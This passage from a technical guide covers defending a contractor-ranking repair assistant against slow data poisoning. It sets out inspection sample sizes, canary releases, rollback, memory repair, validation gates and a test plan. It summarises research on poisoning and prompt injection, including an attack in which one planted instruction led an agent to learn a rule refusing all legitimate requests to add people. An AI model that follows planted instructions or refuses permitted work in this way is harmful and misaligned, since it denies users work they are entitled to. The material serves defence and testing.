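Suppose slow poisoning has lowered A's estimate to 0.50, although A still fixes 60 percent of its jobs. The number of random inspections that the company needs to notice the error is about

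((1.96 × √(e × (1 − e)) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − e))²

where e is the estimate and p is the true rate. The 1.96 allows a false alarm in one check out of 20, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing the error. For a 90 percent chance, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| A's estimate, if the true rate is 0.60 | Inspections for an 80% chance of noticing | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 47 | 63 |
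| 0.50 | 194 | 259 |
| 0.55 | 770 | 1,030 |

A sample of 96 inspections would miss a 10-point error about half the time, even though its margin of error, as pollsters calculate it, is 10 points.

The company can't do 194 inspections for every weekly update, but it doesn't need to, because the caps keep each update small. It should save the large samples for changes that would rank B ahead of A or move a contractor into the top tier.

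Replacing the inspector with an automatic judge can create far more work than it saves if the company wants a firm guarantee. Lonkar's method also measures how much the judge overrates each update, using a second sample scored by a trusted procedure. For the first update, with one measure of success, a 10-point margin and a 5 percent chance of error, Lonkar's formulas give about 13,400 test cases plus 53,600 for checking the judge, with the margin split equally between the two. These bounds are deliberately cautious and cover an unlimited series of later updates.

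In Lonkar's simulations, when the judge overrated updates by 25 points, a gate without this correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten updates. The corrected gate accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 cases in each sample, it accepted only 53 to 76 percent of the good ones. It needed 20,000 cases per sample to accept all the good updates. The simulations used synthetic data and no real agents.

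### Releasing in steps

Engineers call a limited trial release a canary. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails 20 percent of requests but handles only 5 percent of traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1 percent. Google advises running one canary at a time and comparing it with the old version over the same period, because a difference between this month and last month might be due to something else, such as colder weather.

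A small canary limits the damage but produces evidence slowly. If the company handles 400 jobs a week and gives 5 percent of them to the new version, it takes nearly ten weeks to collect 194 repairs for inspection. A canary is therefore better at catching serious faults, such as sending boiler jobs to a firm without a gas licence, than at catching a small error in A's estimate. It also has to run long enough for a quick patch to fail.

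Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, use two stages. The new version first handles 20 percent of cases, then all of them, while the old version keeps making predictions in the background. To decide between them, the system ignores the cases that both got right or both got wrong and calculates

(cases only the new version got right − cases only the old version got right) / √(total of the two)

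The new version stays if the result is at least 1. With 30 cases on one side and 20 on the other, the result is 1.41. This threshold is lenient, since an update that makes no difference would pass about 16 percent of the time. The letting company can use the method for predictions, such as whether an inspector will find a repair sound, but not for choosing a contractor, because the company never learns how contractor A would have done on contractor B's job.

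Sadeghian and colleagues found that staged release can make results worse. When retraining took few resources, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. Some streams contained corrupted data, but none had an attacker who adapted to the defence. The company could reasonably let small changes within the caps skip the canary.

### Rolling back without losing everything

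Returning to a snapshot is quick, but it discards everything the system has learned since. After the 20 weeks of slow poisoning described earlier, A has 8,000 new reports, of which 4,380, or 54.8 percent, say "fixed". Suppose the company traces 700 of the reports to tenants who took discounts from B, and only 20 of those say "fixed". Removing those 700 reports leaves A with 4,360 out of 7,300, or 59.7 percent, and the company keeps most of what it learned in those 20 weeks.

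If the system keeps a running average, the company can subtract the suspect reports. If the system uses a fixed learning rate, the company has to go back to the last snapshot before the first suspect report and reapply the later reports in order, leaving out the suspect ones. For a language model, the company has to repeat the training from that snapshot without the suspect reports.

Recomputing can't replace the reports that A never received because its jobs went to B, so A should get extra jobs for a while. It also can't recover money already paid on B's invoices because, as Lonkar points out, restoring a configuration doesn't reverse what the system has already done outside itself. The procedure also needs rehearsal. OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o, but the full rollback took about 24 hours.

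Stored notes are harder to undo because other notes may depend on them. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair method that records which memories led to which answers, actions and new memories. After someone identifies a faulty memory, the method traces its effects, keeps whatever has independent trusted support, deactivates the rest and repeats only the affected work. In a controlled test, it immediately corrected 85.3 percent of failures, compared with 77.3 percent for the best alternative, and kept every harmless memory. But faults returned in 26.6 percent of cases, more often than with that alternative.

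When nobody knows which memory caused the harmful behaviour, *MemAudit* (2026) ranks memories by how much each contributed to it and how unusual each looks. In its tests, removing the top-ranked memories made attacks much less successful.

### Checking how broad a new rule is

A comparison of success rates can miss a bad rule, because the rule does harm only when it applies to a request. Metales and Grabenheinrich tried to protect small language models by testing each update on facts the model already knew and undoing any update that damaged its answers. With a judge that was right 70 percent of the time, the test barely changed the share of lies among the claims the model learned (14.7 percent with the test and 15.3 percent without it), but it cut the share of new facts learned from 67 to 40 percent. A lie about one fact hardly affects answers about unrelated facts, so the test rejected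 true claims along with false ones.

The broadness check of Noor and Jiang uses requests close to the one that prompted the rule. It answers their attack on a security system, which learned from one planted instruction to refuse all requests to add people to a channel. The check runs after the system has written a rule and before it stores it:

1. A language model generates eight legitimate requests of the same kind, such as adding one person, adding several, or inviting a colleague or an outsider. It works only from the proposed rule and the attack, and never sees the tasks used in the final evaluation.

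2. The check tests the rule's scope. A fixed program looks for rules that block adding, inviting or granting access regardless of where the request came from. A language model also judges whether the rule would block the eight requests. Either finding is enough to class the rule as too broad.

3. A rule that is too broad goes back to the model that wrote it, with instructions to exempt the user's own requests but keep blocking the attack. This happens at most twice.

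4. The check accepts a narrowed rule if it still detects the attack and is no longer too broad. If both attempts fail, the system keeps the narrowest version that detects the attack and logs the case.

In the repair assistant, "refuse second visits" would fail the scope test, but the narrower "refuse second visits requested only in an invoice" would pass and would let A come back with its spare part.

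Noor and Jiang compared the check with a simpler remedy, in which the model writing the rule also sees a matched benign example, a legitimate request that resembles the attack. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed:

| Agent's model | Poisoned | With the broadness check | With a matched benign example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 52% | 88% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 60% | 72% |

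Without poisoning, both agents completed all of these tasks. The check therefore restored three quarters of the task completions lost to poisoning on Nemotron, but less than a third on gpt-oss-120b. The difference between the two remedies on Nemotron could be due to chance. Neither remedy weakened the defence, which stopped all 60 injection attempts in every condition.

The check's main advantage is that nobody has to choose the benign example by hand. It also covers more cases. On Nemotron, requests to add several people at once succeeded in eight of ten runs with the check, compared with three of ten with a single example.

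Half of the Nemotron runs with the check still refused at least one legitimate request. One of the ten broad rules stayed broad after two attempts, and the system kept it. The letting company could send such a rule to a manager instead. In other cases, the rule clearly allowed the request, but the agent still refused it. A check that reads only the rule can't find this fault, so the company should also give the eight requests to a trial copy of the assistant and see what it does.

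### Gates that stop learning

A gate that rejects every update blocks all poisoned updates, but it also stops the system from learning. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) shows how a statistically sound test can end up rejecting every update. Ma and Wu simulated a robot that learned ten pushing tasks, two at the start and eight more one at a time. An update had to improve success on the new task by at least 5 points and lose no more than 5 on any earlier task. To check this, the gate ran the old and new versions from the same starting positions, which were drawn after the update was final. Ma and Wu call these fresh paired checks.

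They applied two methods of calculation to such pairs. The range-based gate uses a margin of error that depends on the number of pairs and allows for the widest possible differences between the versions. Even if both versions do equally well in every pair, it needs 4,229 pairs per task to rule out a 5-point loss when there are three tasks to compare. The paired gate counts how often the two versions' results differ. If they never differ in n pairs, the share of cases in which the new version does worse is very probably below

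1 − β^(1/n)

where β is the accepted chance of error, about 0.0025 here. That takes only 117 pairs to rule out the same loss.

With 2,000 trial runs for each update, the paired gate admitted 81 of 256 updates (31.6 percent), while the range-based gate admitted none. With 20,000 runs, the paired gate admitted 229 and the range-based gate still admitted none. No update that the paired gate admitted broke the requirements.

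Ma and Wu then let each decision affect what the robot learned next, again with 2,000 trial runs per update. The best learner adopted every update without a gate and practised old examples along with new ones, a method called replay. Its final success rate was 100 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for the paired gate and 31.4 percent for a robot that never updated. The paired gate failed to adopt any good update in 60 percent of the rounds that offered one.

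The learner using replay could safely accept everything because all the examples were honest. If B had supplied some of them, a learner without a gate would have accepted those too. A learner with neither a gate nor replay finished at 28.1 percent, worse than never updating. The simulation was deliberately simple, and one of the possible updates always left earlier tasks undisturbed, so the percentages probably won't apply to real robots or repair assistants. But any operator can calculate the share of rounds in which a good update was available and the gate adopted none.

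The gate's reference version shouldn't change with every update, or small losses will add up. Lonkar therefore compares every update with a fixed reference and adds up the permitted losses whenever the operator replaces it. Ma and Wu point out that a fixed reference can miss the loss of later gains. A skill that rises from 30 to 90 percent and then falls to 26 is still within 5 points of where it began. They raise the reference when a test shows that the new version is at least as good.

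Gates can also be looser for changes that are easy to recheck. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating every accepted change as provisional. Its example is GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that checks a remembered fact about a project before using it and drops facts that stay unused.

### Testing the whole defence

The company can test its limits on an isolated copy of the assistant, using simulated tenants and contractors whose true success rates it knows. Each run with an attack should be paired with a run that uses the same random numbers but has no attack, so that the difference between their results is the attack's effect. The simulated attacker should know all the limits. If 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is very probably below 1 percent.

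The company should write down the pass conditions before testing. Sadeghian and colleagues expected their system to match or beat simpler policies everywhere, but it sometimes did worse. They could report this clearly because they had stated the expectation in advance.

In every test below except the last, contractor A fixes 60 percent of its jobs and contractor B fixes 50 percent. Each contractor has 100 recent inspections. Tenants' reports together have a weight of 5 and can move an estimate by at most 0.45 points a week. The company counts 40 tenants' reports a week for each contractor, two from each of 20 buildings. These figures suit this example, and another operator would set its own according to how much harm errors would do.

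| Test | What to measure | Pass condition | Limit on the cost to honest sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst of false complaints about A | Fall in A's estimate; time to the alarm | At most 0.45 points in the first week and 3 in total; alarm within two weeks | Honest reports from that week still count after the investigation |
| A slow campaign timed to stay under the caps and alarms | Largest change in each estimate over two years; jobs diverted to B | At most 3 points for each contractor, even without an alarm; B never overtakes A | Without an attack, at most one false alarm per contractor in five years |
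| The same campaign with 10, 100 and 1,000 identities | How the effect grows with the number of accounts | Still at most 3 points with 1,000 accounts | A new tenant's report has at least half the weight of an established tenant's |
| False disputes about A, and fake praise meant to incriminate it | A's tier; delays to its payments | No demotion without a confirmed overcharge; no penalty for praise that A didn't arrange | The company pays A's correct invoices within 14 days |
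| Attackers in three buildings fill the report quota and flood the inspectors with complaints | Honest reports counted; random inspections completed | At least 34 of the 40 places go to other buildings; every planned random inspection takes place | An inspector answers a genuine complaint within two weeks |
| A genuine fall in A's rate from 80 to 65 percent, with B at 75 | Weeks until B gets most of the jobs; extra failed repairs | Ten weeks or less in nine runs out of ten | At most 360 extra failed repairs |

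The 3-point limit follows from the cap on weight, which keeps A's estimate above 0.57 even if every tenant lies. A larger fall in the simulation would mean that the software doesn't apply the cap correctly, or that some other signal affects the estimate without being capped.

An assistant that never learned anything would do very well in the first five tests, so the same settings have to pass all six. In the last test, the speed of learning depends mostly on inspections. If an inspector checks ten of A's jobs a week and the company averages the latest 100 results, A's average falls below 75 percent after about 34 new inspections, or three and a half weeks. Chance makes some runs much slower, so the pass condition allows ten weeks. If the company averaged the latest 1,000 results instead, this would take about 34 weeks.

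### Signs that the limits are wrong

Limits are probably too tight if many unrelated contractors' estimates sit at their caps for weeks, if inspections keep confirming changes that tenants had already reported, or if a gate rejects nearly everything. When half the new claims were lies, one gate that Metales and Grabenheinrich tested undid 94 of 100 batches, including the true claims in them. Google warns that staff may start to ignore or switch off a check that raises too many false alarms.

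Limits are probably too loose if tenants' reports pull estimates away from the inspectors' findings, or if the assistant often changes its preferred contractor and inspections then reverse the change. Other bad signs are that most of a change comes from one building or a group of new accounts, or that alarms come after jobs have moved to another contractor.

A single estimate that stays at its cap could mean a real change or a poisoning campaign, so the company should send an inspector before changing the cap.

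### Responding to a suspected campaign

1. Stop untrusted reports from changing the affected estimates, but keep collecting them as evidence. Other contractors' estimates can carry on as usual.

2. Review all invoices from the contractors involved before paying them.

3. Return the affected estimates to the last snapshot that inspections support.

4. Inspect a random sample of both A's and B's recent jobs, not only those that drew complaints.

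5. Trace the suspect reports to accounts, buildings and payments, and look for notes and summaries that depend on them. Don't penalise B merely because it gained from the reports.

6. Recompute the estimates without the suspect reports. If leaving out one doubtful group would reverse the order of A and B, inspect more jobs before deciding.

7. Start learning again in steps, and add the campaign to the simulated tests.

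The hardest decision is when to resume retraining after corrupted data has forced a rollback. Sadeghian and colleagues' system blocks retraining until 200 consecutive items have passed its quality checks or a time limit runs out. B's false reports would pass any such quality check, so the letting company should wait until a new random sample of inspections agrees with the remaining tenants' reports.
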